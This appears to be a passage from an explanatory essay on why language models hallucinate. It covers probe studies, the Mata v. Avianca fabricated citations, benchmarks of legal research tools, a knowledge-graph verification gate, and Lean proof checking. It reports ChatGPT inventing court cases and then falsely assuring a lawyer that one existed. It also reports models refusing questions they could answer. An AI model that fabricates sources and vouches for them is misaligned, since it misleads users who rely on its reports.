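In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied questions that do have answers. They took 12,293 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and asked Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model to complete sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They divided the wrong answers by how much each depended on the person or thing named in the prompt. To measure this, they blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the prompt and recorded how much the model's probabilities changed.

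If the probabilities changed more than they did for an average correct answer, the researchers called the error an associated hallucination. For example, a model might give Chicago as Obama's birthplace because "Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together in its training text. If the change was smaller, they called the error an unassociated hallucination, as when a model has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston and guesses that she was born in Portland.

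They then trained classifiers, known as probes, to separate each kind of error from correct answers. The AUROC for Llama was as follows:

| Signal | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Hidden state at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.48 |

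The signals work well when the model has little to recall about the subject, but poorly when it recalls a misleading association. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, and only indirectly whether the answer is true. This would explain the false answer about Karpathy's paper.

Their result fits poorly with the strong version of the gap-filling account in particular. The account best explains unassociated hallucinations, where almost nothing constrains the model's answer. These hallucinations made up 84% of Llama's errors in this test and were the easiest to detect. The errors that escaped detection arose where the training data constrained the model toward the wrong answer.

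Training a model to abstain produced the same pattern. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations paired with refusals and 1,000 unchanged correct answers. The model then declined 82% of new questions of the unassociated type. When they used associated hallucinations instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that type. Training can therefore teach a model to abstain at a real gap in its knowledge, although the model trained on unassociated hallucinations also declined 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly.

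Among the least viewed subjects on Wikipedia, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. Among the most viewed, the figures were 34% and 14%. A system that only checks whether a subject is familiar would therefore miss many errors about popular subjects.

Models may have signals other than familiarity with a name. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) reports directions in Gemma 2 and Pythia models that distinguish correct from incorrect recall of particular facts before the model answers. These could in principle catch a false claim about a famous person, but judging by Cheang and colleagues' figures, the signal would probably be weak for errors that come from strong associations.

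### What a probe may be detecting

A probe can also score well without detecting whether the model knows a particular fact. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) points out that models hallucinate more in some subject areas and on some types of question, so a probe could score well just by learning to recognize the area or type.

Wording alone doesn't seem to fully explain these signals. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tested a classifier that used only the words and lengths of questions and answers from 7,227 trivia trials. Its AUROC for predicting whether a model's second answer would be correct was just 0.585. But a classifier this simple can miss subtler differences, such as how hard a question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) accounted for difficulty in a study of models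 that pass a text through the same layers repeatedly. With difficulty accounted for, hidden states from early in a model's reasoning added little to predictions across different questions, but they could still distinguish a correct from an incorrect answer to the same question.

Much of the signal that probes detect inside a model also appears in its output confidence. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of the probe signal on average across 14 models. How much remained depended on the model's architecture and training, so a result from one family of models may not hold for another.

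There is also little evidence for a single, general signal of truth. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi et al., 2026) compared the directions that separate right from wrong answers on three benchmarks. In two small models, these directions were almost unrelated, and a direction learned from science questions didn't transfer to questions about popular misconceptions. Servedio et al. (2025) criticize earlier work on truthfulness for relying on artificial true and false statements that don't resemble what models write.

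These objections limit how far the findings generalize, but the strong claim is true only if models have no usable signal that an answer is unknown. The models tested here have one for unfamiliar names and unanswerable questions, and steering experiments show that it can control whether they abstain. But most of these models are small, and the largest of known size has 35 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3, which guessed Adam Kalai's birthday.

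The threshold a model uses for answering may explain why it still answers despite having such a signal. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a small model judged 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. The information needed for a correct verdict was present until the last step, where a badly placed threshold produced a wrong answer. Better rewards could move such a threshold without teaching the model new facts, as the incentive account predicts. But where the signals for known and unknown answers overlap, as they do for Obama and Chicago, any threshold that prevents more false answers will also block more true ones.

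## Invented court citations and legal research tools

Unlike an obscure person's birthday, a published court decision is easy to look up, so a reader can check whether a cited case exists. Language models still invent cases, and lawyers have cited them in court filings.

### How ChatGPT cited a case that doesn't exist

In *Mata v. Avianca*, Roberto Mata sued the airline because a metal serving cart struck his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year deadline under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT.

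Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes how Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue the point and got a reply that cited no cases. After he entered prompts such as "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", ChatGPT produced cases, at least six of which don't exist. According to Avianca, Mata had cited no existing authority for his argument, so the correct reply may have been that there was nothing to cite.

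One invention was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). A citation in this form gives the parties, the volume (925), the reporter (the third series of the Federal Reporter), the first page, the court and the year. ChatGPT also generated part of the supposed opinion. Castel compared the details with the record:

| Detail | ChatGPT's version | The record |
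|---|---|---|
| Parties | Varghese and China Southern Airlines | No party named Varghese in this court since at least 2010 |
| Volume and year | 925 F.3d, 2019 | A real volume with decisions from 2019 |
| Page and court | 1339, Eleventh Circuit | *J.D. v. Azar*, a District of Columbia Circuit case that starts on page 1291 |
| Docket number | 18-13694 | *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General* |
| Judges | Jordan, Rosenbaum and Higginbotham | Real judges, but Higginbotham sits on the Fifth Circuit |

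Legal texts contain so many citations that a model can learn their form very well, including which years go with which volumes. Castel looked up what the reporters actually contain at nine of the false citations, some of which came from inside the fake opinions. The order gives the real year for eight of the nine, and ChatGPT's year matched in all eight. Its court matched in five of the nine.

The standard format of a legal citation doesn't determine which parties appear on which page. If many texts cite a famous case, they establish that combination, but nothing can establish it for a case that never happened. The model can therefore produce a correctly formatted citation to a case that doesn't exist.

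The fake opinion has a similar flaw on a larger scale. It starts with Susan Varghese suing over a death, then turns to Anish Varghese, whom the airline had kept off an overbooked flight. Each passage resembles part of a judgment, but together they don't describe a single dispute, just as the image patches fit their neighbors but don't form a coherent whole.

Schwartz looked up *Varghese* and couldn't find it, but didn't tell the court. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two leading legal databases. Castel fined the two lawyers involved and their firm $5,000.

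Other evidence suggests that models know some legal sources much better than others. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked the laws and precedents that models mentioned in exam answers. The hallucination rate was 66.9% for precedents and 14.8% for laws. Adding the text of the law to the prompt reduced hallucinations in every model. The difference in rates fits the gap-filling account if training texts repeat laws more often than individual precedents, which seems likely, but precedents may also be harder to summarize accurately.

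### How many filings contain invented material

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it contained 2,334 by November 23, 2026. The number of cases per quarter fell from 462 at the start of the year to 435 and then 376, which Charlotin attributes largely to better models and tools. The recent figures may still rise as he finds more decisions.

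Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged, but not those in which the hallucination itself was only alleged. It doesn't attempt to cover every fake citation, so it misses fabrications that nobody noticed or that the court didn't discuss. Its coverage is strongest for the United States.

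Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park examined millions of court filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid citations, according to their abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). About 6% of citations were defective in every year, including the years before chatbots. AI could still have invented a few thousand citations, which would hardly be visible among so many human errors.

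Sobel and colleagues separately require that a citation refer to an authority that exists and that it describe that authority defensibly. Mata's brief met neither requirement. It cited cases that didn't exist, and Castel noted that most of the real cases it cited didn't support its claims. Demir (2026) reports in *Commit or Abstain?* that 933 (42%) of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database in October 2026 involved a real authority that didn't support the point it was cited for.

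### Giving the model the documents

Legal publishers have tried to solve the problem by connecting models to their databases. The usual method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), has four steps:

1. The user enters a question.
2. Search software looks for relevant passages in the database. A keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question. An embedding search converts the question and the passages into lists of numbers and ranks passages by how close their numbers are to the question's.
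3. The software adds the best matches to the prompt.
4. The model writes an answer based on the question and these passages, often with links to the sources.

In terms of probabilities, the model now draws its answer from

$$\hat p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, passages})$$

instead of *p̂*(answer | question). Good passages make a correct answer more probable, but they don't reduce the probability of a false one to zero.

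RAG can greatly reduce invented sources. As Tay writes in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, academic search tools that use it have largely stopped making up references, and the remaining errors mostly come from faulty catalog data. But access to a search engine doesn't always prevent invented citations. The guest post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report about a British prosecutor who cited an imaginary precedent. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

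### Testing commercial legal tools

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". To test such claims, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 questions to three commercial tools between March and May 2024 (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024). They registered the questions in advance, so they couldn't pick ones the tools had already failed. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as a decision's author, and 22 contained a false premise.

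The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. For example, an answer that says "There is no right to same-sex marriage in the United States" is a hallucination because the statement is false. An answer that correctly says the Constitution protects this right but cites *Miranda v. Arizona* is also a hallucination, because that case doesn't support the claim. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

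| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a database. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was as low as Lexis+ AI's mainly because it gave so many incomplete answers. Excluding incomplete answers, about 46% of Practical Law's answers contained a hallucination, compared with 44% of Westlaw's and 21% of Lexis+ AI's. Westlaw's answers were the longest, which gave them more chances to include an error. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, so these rates don't describe everyday use, and the products have changed since 2024.

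### Three ways retrieval can fail

A RAG system can fail because the search finds nothing relevant. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool credited him with *Luther v. Locke*, a real opinion by another judge, when the correct response was that the database contained none of his opinions. The search had probably matched "judge" and the name of the plaintiff, William Luther.

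A search can also return the wrong passage when a better one exists. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. In other cases the source covered the right subject but came from the wrong jurisdiction or had since been overruled.

Finally, the model can misread the right passage. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognized players' intellectual property rights in the online game Second Life. In the cited passage, the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game.

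Only the Wilgarten example is plainly a gap. A wrong passage does constrain the answer, though badly, as outdated training data can. If the model misreads the right passage, the input fixed the correct answer and the model failed to follow it. Magesh and colleagues estimated how often different causes contributed to each tool's hallucinations:

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
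|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source didn't apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error of reading or reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |

A hallucination could have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%. The top row combines searches that found nothing relevant with those that found the wrong thing, so true gaps account for a smaller share of hallucinations than that row shows. For Westlaw, reading and reasoning errors were much more common than search failures.

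### Newer tests

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, studied eight systems built for research, which combined two search methods with four models. The 317 questions concerned the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) and a national civil code in French. The table shows the share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim:

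| Model | Civil code, keyword search | Civil code, embedding search | GDPR, keyword search | GDPR, embedding search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 32% | 30% | 48% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 41% | 14% | 20% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 16% | 10% | 31% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 8% | 22% | 20% | 36% |

With the same keyword search of the civil code, the rate ranged from 8% to 46% depending on the model, so much of the difference came from how the models used the search results. The search method also mattered, since GPT-5 did better with keywords on both laws, while GPT-4 did better with embeddings. These figures need some caution because a stricter measure, which counts only contradicted claims, should never give a higher rate but does for several systems.

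Demir tested more directly what models do when the right authority is missing. The model was given passages from American court opinions that cite a case for its holding, meaning what the court decided. It had to pick the correct holding from five candidates or answer that none was correct. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

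| Model | Picked a holding when none was correct | Chose "none" when a correct holding was present |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 30% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 2% |

Jev is a "decision model", which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The other four are ordinary generative models, and those with adjustable reasoning ran at a low setting. As in OpenAI's test with deleted images, every model faced the same gap, yet the error rate varied almost threefold. Demir suggests that the generative models guess more because their training rewards answering, as the incentive account predicts.

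Training also improved a small model's ability to detect that the correct holding was missing. Before training, Qwen3-8B chose "none" for most questions, whether or not a correct holding was present. Training on 10,000 labeled examples raised its AUROC for separating the two kinds of question from 0.66 to 0.89. However, it also chose "none" less often, and its rate of false picks rose from 22% to 38%.

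A second model can catch some of these errors. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if another decision model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all questions. But the share of questions sent to a person even though a correct holding was present rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

### What looking up a citation can settle

The record of published decisions is complete enough to expose most invented cases. The nonprofit Free Law Project offers a free tool that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). But a language model can write a citation without consulting any such record. Unless developers add a mandatory check, nothing stops it from naming a case that isn't in the record.

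Users may also wrongly assume that a tool verifies its citations. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who believed that her AI tool was connected to Westlaw and checked its own citations. She was mistaken, and nonexistent authorities appeared in eight court filings.

A system that checks citations can still leave a false claim in its answer. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software adds citations after the model has written the answer and leaves out cases marked as overruled. If so, the reader sees the outdated rule without the citation that would have shown it was overruled.

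A lookup also can't establish that a real case supports the argument it is cited for. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that this depends on factors such as the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the proceedings. Westlaw's tool, for instance, cited *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the money. The case exists, so the citation would pass a lookup, but the Supreme Court held the opposite.

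## A fact-checking gate built on a knowledge graph

A legal research tool can show users an invented case if nothing forces it to look the case up. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) describes a system from November 2025 that makes this lookup compulsory. The Licensing Oracle compares each factual claim in a model's answer with a structured record, and if any claim fails, the user sees "I don't know" instead of the answer. In December, Ackermann and Emanuilov presented the results as evidence that only an outside check can eliminate hallucination.

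### Triples and constraints

A knowledge graph stores information as a network of nodes and edges. Wikidata is a well-known example. In the Resource Description Framework, a common format that *Is SHACL Suitable for Data Quality Assessment?* (2025) describes, each fact is a triple with a subject, a predicate and an object. Ackermann and Emanuilov's river graph includes these triples, with distances in meters:

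| Subject | Predicate | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado River | length | 2334000.0 |
| Colorado River | source elevation | 2743.0 |
| Colorado River | traverses | State of Colorado |

Most of the data came from DBpedia, a knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia. The river graph has 118,047 triples covering 9,538 US rivers, an average of about 12 per river.

The Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL) is a web standard for checking whether a graph meets stated constraints. Ackermann and Emanuilov wrote seven such constraints for rivers. For example, a river's length must be positive, its source must be higher than its mouth, and its tributaries must themselves be rivers. Constraints like these can catch an impossible value but not a plausible wrong one, such as a length of 2,500 km for the Colorado, which satisfies all seven.

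A constraint can also be wrong. Ackermann and Emanuilov mention overlapping lifetimes as a possible constraint for a second graph, which records who influenced whom in philosophy. Applied strictly, that constraint would reject the true claim that Aristotle influenced Thomas Aquinas, who was born about 1,500 years after Aristotle died. A better constraint would rule out only influence from people not yet born, such as Galileo influencing Aristotle.

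### Two claims about the Colorado River

Suppose a user asks how long the Colorado River is. The system works as follows:

1. Software retrieves the part of the graph around the river, following up to three links.
2. The language model writes an answer using the question and these triples.
3. A second model, GLiNER, finds the names in the answer, and the software converts each factual claim into a triple.
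4. The gate looks for each triple in the graph. If one is missing, it returns "I don't know".
5. If the triple is there, the gate checks it against the constraints and abstains if it violates one.
6. If every claim passes, the user sees the answer.

If the model writes that the river is 2,334 km long, the gate finds a matching triple in the graph and releases the answer. If the model writes 2,500 km, the gate finds no match and the user sees "I don't know". The gate doesn't correct the length, even though the graph contains the right figure.

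The constraints don't stop this false claim, because the gate applies them only to triples it has already found in the graph. They can therefore catch only errors in the graph itself.

The published outline also allows mistakes. In Ackermann and Emanuilov's own example, the extracted length is "2334000" but the graph contains "2334000.0", so the gate would refuse a true answer unless the software treats the two as equal. If the extractor finds no claims in an answer, the gate has nothing to check and releases it. The gate also doesn't check whether a claim answers the question, so a reply that gave the height of the river's source instead of its length would pass. Ackermann and Emanuilov concede that the system can't tell which Colorado River is meant, since Texas has one too.

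### Results on rivers and philosophers

Ackermann and Emanuilov generated 17,726 questions from the river data and compared several systems:

| System | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 4,208 | 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite alone | 12,174 | 50.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B alone | 7,839 | 16.7% |
| Gemma trained on river facts | 17,725 | 8.5% |
| Gemma trained to abstain | 17,725 | 8.6% |
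| Gemini with retrieved passages | 23,781 | 89.5% |
| Graph retrieval with the gate | 16,626 | 89.1% |

The system with the gate also scored 89.0% on 595 questions about philosophers, such as who influenced Immanuel Kant. Ackermann and Emanuilov report no false answers in either subject on claims outside the graph.

The models on their own answered from memory, while the last two systems received facts from the data behind the questions. Those facts explain the jump in accuracy, since retrieval without a gate did just as well. Like other gains from better evidence, this one doesn't support gap-filling over the rival accounts.

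The comparison is also weak because Ackermann and Emanuilov ran each condition only once, and the number of questions varied widely between conditions. The retrieval test covered more questions than the dataset contains. To isolate the gate's effect, they would need to give the same model the same questions and retrieved facts, with and without the gate.

The graph isn't fully independent either, because a language model supplied about 15% of its attributes, filling in missing river names and measurements. Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge that this is potentially circular. If the model invented a river's length, the gate would release answers that repeated the invented length and refuse answers that gave the true one.

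### Perfect scores by design

The main result is an abstention precision of 1.0. Ackermann and Emanuilov define this measure as

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{\text{abstentions where the graph did not support the claim}}{\text{all abstentions}}$$

They also count an abstention as appropriate if the claim violated a constraint. The gate abstains only for these two reasons, so if the software works, its score has to be 1.0 and its rate of false answers on claims outside the graph has to be zero. These scores show that the lookup works if the extractor turns every claim into the right triple, an assumption Ackermann and Emanuilov did not test.

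Abstention precision concerns the answers the gate withheld. But in their December paper, Ackermann and Emanuilov explain the score of 1.0 as meaning that every answer the gate permitted was correct. That describes a separate measure, licensed answer accuracy, for which the November paper also reports 1.0.

If every released answer was correct, the system must have abstained on the other 1,818 of its 16,626 questions. Many of these probably had an answer in the graph, because Ackermann and Emanuilov generated the questions from the same river data. Each refusal still counts as appropriate, because the model's claim wasn't in the graph.

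The gate was less effective at enforcing the constraints, rejecting only half of the claims that violated them. If this test followed the published procedure, the violations that the gate missed must have been in the graph, because it rejects everything else. The graph would then have contained errors, which the gate released as facts. The number of constraints is also unclear, since the paper has seven but the dataset's page, s-emanuilov's *Rivers Knowledge Graph with Formal Ontology and Constraints*, lists 15.

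### What one small model can show about training

Ackermann and Emanuilov base their case against training on tests of Gemma 3 4B, a model with about four billion parameters. They trained one copy on examples in which "I don't know" replaced wrong answers. Afterward, 56.7% of its abstentions were appropriate, and it abstained on 63.7% of the questions where it should have.

They describe 56.7% as barely better than chance, which they put at 50%. But the chance rate depends on how often abstaining is the right response. Before training, Gemma would have answered about 83% of the questions wrongly. If it should abstain on those questions, then abstaining at random would be right about 83% of the time. By that standard, the trained model did worse than random, which suggests that this particular training went badly.

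The copy trained on river facts gives another reason for doubt. Ackermann and Emanuilov say they trained it on the entire dataset and tested it on 17,725 of the 17,726 questions, yet its accuracy fell by half. They attribute the drop to forgetting and to the difficulty of adding facts through fine-tuning. A fault in the training or scoring could also explain its poor results on questions it had already seen. They also put the accuracy of pure guessing at 20%, higher than any of Gemma's three scores.

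In the December paper, Ackermann and Emanuilov conclude that hallucination persists even when incentives encourage abstention. But none of their conditions varied a reward, and Gemma learned by imitating examples. Jha and colleagues did vary the reward, and their Qwen model's extra abstentions mainly replaced wrong answers.

Other researchers have also had more success with training. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) presents VeriFY, a method that trains models to check their own answers. On benchmarks outside the training data, it consistently reduced wrong answers while attempting many more questions than other abstention methods. One of those methods, knowledge probing, often attempted fewer than 30% of HotpotQA questions. VeriFY doesn't eliminate false answers, but one small model's failed run isn't enough to conclude that training or incentives fail in general.

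### The price of an incomplete record

One advantage of the gate is that software can reject unsupported claims without estimating anyone's confidence, because the record's contents are clearly defined. If the record is complete and correct, every rejection blocks a false claim.

If the record is incomplete, the gate also refuses true claims. Suppose 90% of a model's proposed answers are true and the record contains no errors. The results then depend on how many of the true answers the record contains:

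| Share of true answers in the record | Released | True but refused | False and refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 4.5% | 10% |
| 45% | 40.5% | 49.5% | 10% |

Abstention precision is perfect in every row by Ackermann and Emanuilov's definition. Yet nearly a third of the refusals withhold a true answer at 95% coverage, and more than four-fifths do at 45% coverage.

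*MedRAGChecker* (2026) shows a similar effect in medicine. The system judges claims in biomedical answers with a language-based checker, alone or combined with a knowledge graph. The checker alone measured a hallucination rate of 29.2%. Adding DRKG, a graph built for finding new uses for drugs, raised the rate to 34.2%, while adding BioPortal lowered it to 25.2%. BioPortal covered at least 93% of the claims on all four datasets, but DRKG covered only 45% on one of them. An incomplete graph can therefore make a model look less truthful than it is.

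Software could fill some of these gaps by inferring new facts from recorded ones. Ackermann and Emanuilov's gate checks one triple at a time, so it may refuse a true claim that depends on several. W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Rules* (2026), a draft web standard, describes rules that add inferred triples to a graph. One such rule could identify a grandmother from two parent-child links. Inference doesn't help when the missing fact is isolated, such as the length of a river.

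### Newer gates and where they fail

Newer systems test some of the steps that Ackermann and Emanuilov took for granted. *CLAIMGATE* (Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that listens to conversations, checks claims against official texts, and labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not covered. The main test used Florida and Texas traffic laws, summaries of federal court decisions, and 141 claims that the researchers wrote themselves.

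The language model restates the claim, picks one of five retrieved rules, quotes it, and reports whether the two match. Ordinary code then converts this comparison into a verdict. A serious error means labeling a supported claim as contradicted, or the reverse:

| Version | Accuracy | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieved rules | 59.6% | 20 |
| Model gives the verdict directly | 78.7% | 13 |
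| Full system | 80.1% | 5 |
| Full system, ten retrieved rules | 85.1% | 10 |
| Full system, correct rule always included | 85.8% | 7 |

Of the full system's 28 errors, 23 were needless abstentions, and 13 of those followed a search that missed the relevant rule. Always including the correct rule improved accuracy but did not reduce serious errors, so most serious errors came from comparing the claim with the rule. Ackermann and Emanuilov's gate avoids this step by looking for an exact match, but it can handle only claims that fit into a triple.

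Exact matching also causes problems. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) tested a checker for explanations of credit card recommendations. A conventional program selects the cards, and a language model explains the choice and lists the evidence, names and numbers behind each claim. The checker compares this list with the program's output. It rejected 80.3% of GPT-4o-mini's claims and 47.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

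Gupta stresses that these are not hallucination rates. Many claims failed because they cited the wrong type of evidence, and some failed because the checker treats 2400.0 and 2400.00 as different numbers. The checker can also miss a false number if the model mentions it in the explanation but leaves it off the list. When the models had one chance to repair rejected claims, the share of Sonnet's claims that passed rose from 52.1% to 54.3%. But the average number of verified claims per explanation fell by about 0.5, so a higher pass rate can come with a less informative answer.

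For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Hintsanen's gate, which has no record of facts, let through an unsupported answer on 70% of the questions with conflicting sources. The gate and an instruction to abstain together reduced hallucination to between 0% and 4% across all the questions, using about 22 model calls per question.

In Hintsanen's second test, which supplied no text, GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62 of 100 questions with the instruction alone and on all 100 with the gate. The gate's formula explains much of this difference. Without a text, an answer always scores zero for text overlap, so it can pass only if its scores for agreement and stability add up to at least 1.35 out of 2. This makes it harder for true answers to pass, as well as false ones.

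### Certainty and scope

Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, proposed that every sufficiently expressive AI system faces a version of this trade-off. For a system *M*, certainty *C* is one minus its probability of error on its worst input. Scope *S* is the Kolmogorov complexity of its possible inputs plus that of its possible outputs, where Kolmogorov complexity means the length of the shortest program that can produce a description of something. The conjecture is that

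$$C(M) \cdot S(M) \le k$$

for some constant *k* between 0 and 1 that is the same for all such systems. A system that never errs would then need to have a very narrow scope.

Immediato (2025) first objected that nobody can compute these quantities or easily apply the conjecture in practice. *No Universal Hyperbola* (Immediato, 2025) then disproved the published formula under both standard versions of Kolmogorov complexity. In one version, every description takes at least one bit, so *S* is at least 2. A system that never errs has *C* = 1, so the product *C* × *S* is at least 2, which is above the limit *k*. For the other version, Immediato assumes a system that always answers correctly, given a finite set of questions and a complicated finite set of answers. The system is perfectly certain, and its scope can be arbitrarily large.

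This counterexample is in effect a complete lookup table. It refutes the formula, but filling in the table correctly is still difficult in practice.

Floridi's measures also match the intuition poorly. The set of all texts under 1,000 characters is enormous, but its complexity is low because a short program can describe it. A system that always fails on one question has a certainty of zero, even if it answers every other question correctly. Floridi suspected that the trade-off was an empirical regularity, not a theorem. His suggestion that evaluators report coverage alongside confidence doesn't depend on the formula, and following it would have made Ackermann and Emanuilov's perfect scores easier to interpret.

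*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves a related limit. If a system never makes a false claim and people trust it not to, it can't match human reasoners on every task. For any such system, there is some problem that a person can provably solve but the system can't. The proof borrows from Gödel's work on the limits of formal mathematics and applies to tasks such as checking computer programs. Like Imamura's theorem on abstention, the result doesn't show how common such problems are.

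## Mathematics with a proof checker

A gate that looks up everyday facts has to refuse true claims that are missing from its record. A proof checker tests whether a proof follows from the axioms of mathematics by fixed rules, so it doesn't need such a record and can accept a theorem that nobody has proved before, as long as the proof is complete.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Leo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft. It is now the most popular system of its kind among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Its main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that new proofs can use.

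Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, introduces the language with a very small theorem:

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  sorry
```

The formal statement, 2 = 2, comes after the colon, and the proof comes after `by`. Here the proof is missing, and `sorry` stands in for it. This placeholder is the closest thing in Lean to "I don't know". It lets an author carry on without a proof, but Lean normally warns that the theorem depends on `sorry`.

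When a language model writes the proof, the process has four steps:

1. A person or a model writes the formal statement.
2. The model writes a candidate proof, usually as a series of short commands.
3. Lean expands the commands into a full proof, in which each step rests on an axiom, a definition or an earlier theorem.
4. A small program, the kernel, checks every step and rejects the proof if any of them fails.

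Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The model can propose anything because nobody has to trust it. Anyone who doubts the kernel can run a different one, since Lean's developers (2026) host several that other programmers wrote independently.

Suppose a proof goes from *a* − *b* = *c* to *a* = *c* − *b*, which has the wrong sign. If *a* is 5, *b* is 2 and *c* is 3, the new equation becomes 5 = 1. No valid proof of that step exists, so Lean rejects it. Lean also rejects a proof that cites a theorem missing from its libraries. Models do invent such names, and the instructions for *AIProver* (2026), a system that translates research mathematics into Lean, warn against "invented lemma names". An invented lemma name is like an invented court case, except that Lean looks up every name automatically.

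### The October 2026 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial results for 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. Retraction Watch adds that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes that included proof repairs and corrected statements.

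None of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. About 45% of the 722 papers had Lean code. OpenAI had warned in the release notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some of the results without it "could have issues".

The withdrawals alone are weak evidence that checking works. More than half of the papers had no Lean code, and a single error caused all three withdrawals, so chance could easily explain why it affected unchecked papers. The way Lean works is better evidence, because a wrong sign in a proof step would have stopped the proof from compiling, as in the example with 5 = 1.

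However, Lean code doesn't always cover a paper's main result. By Xena's count, the release has code for 290 theorems, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved more than this.

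### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

Even when the code does state the main theorem, Lean can't check that the formal version means the same as the English one. A small example shows how the two can differ. This is a definition of a prime number:

```
def IsPrime (n : Nat) : Prop :=
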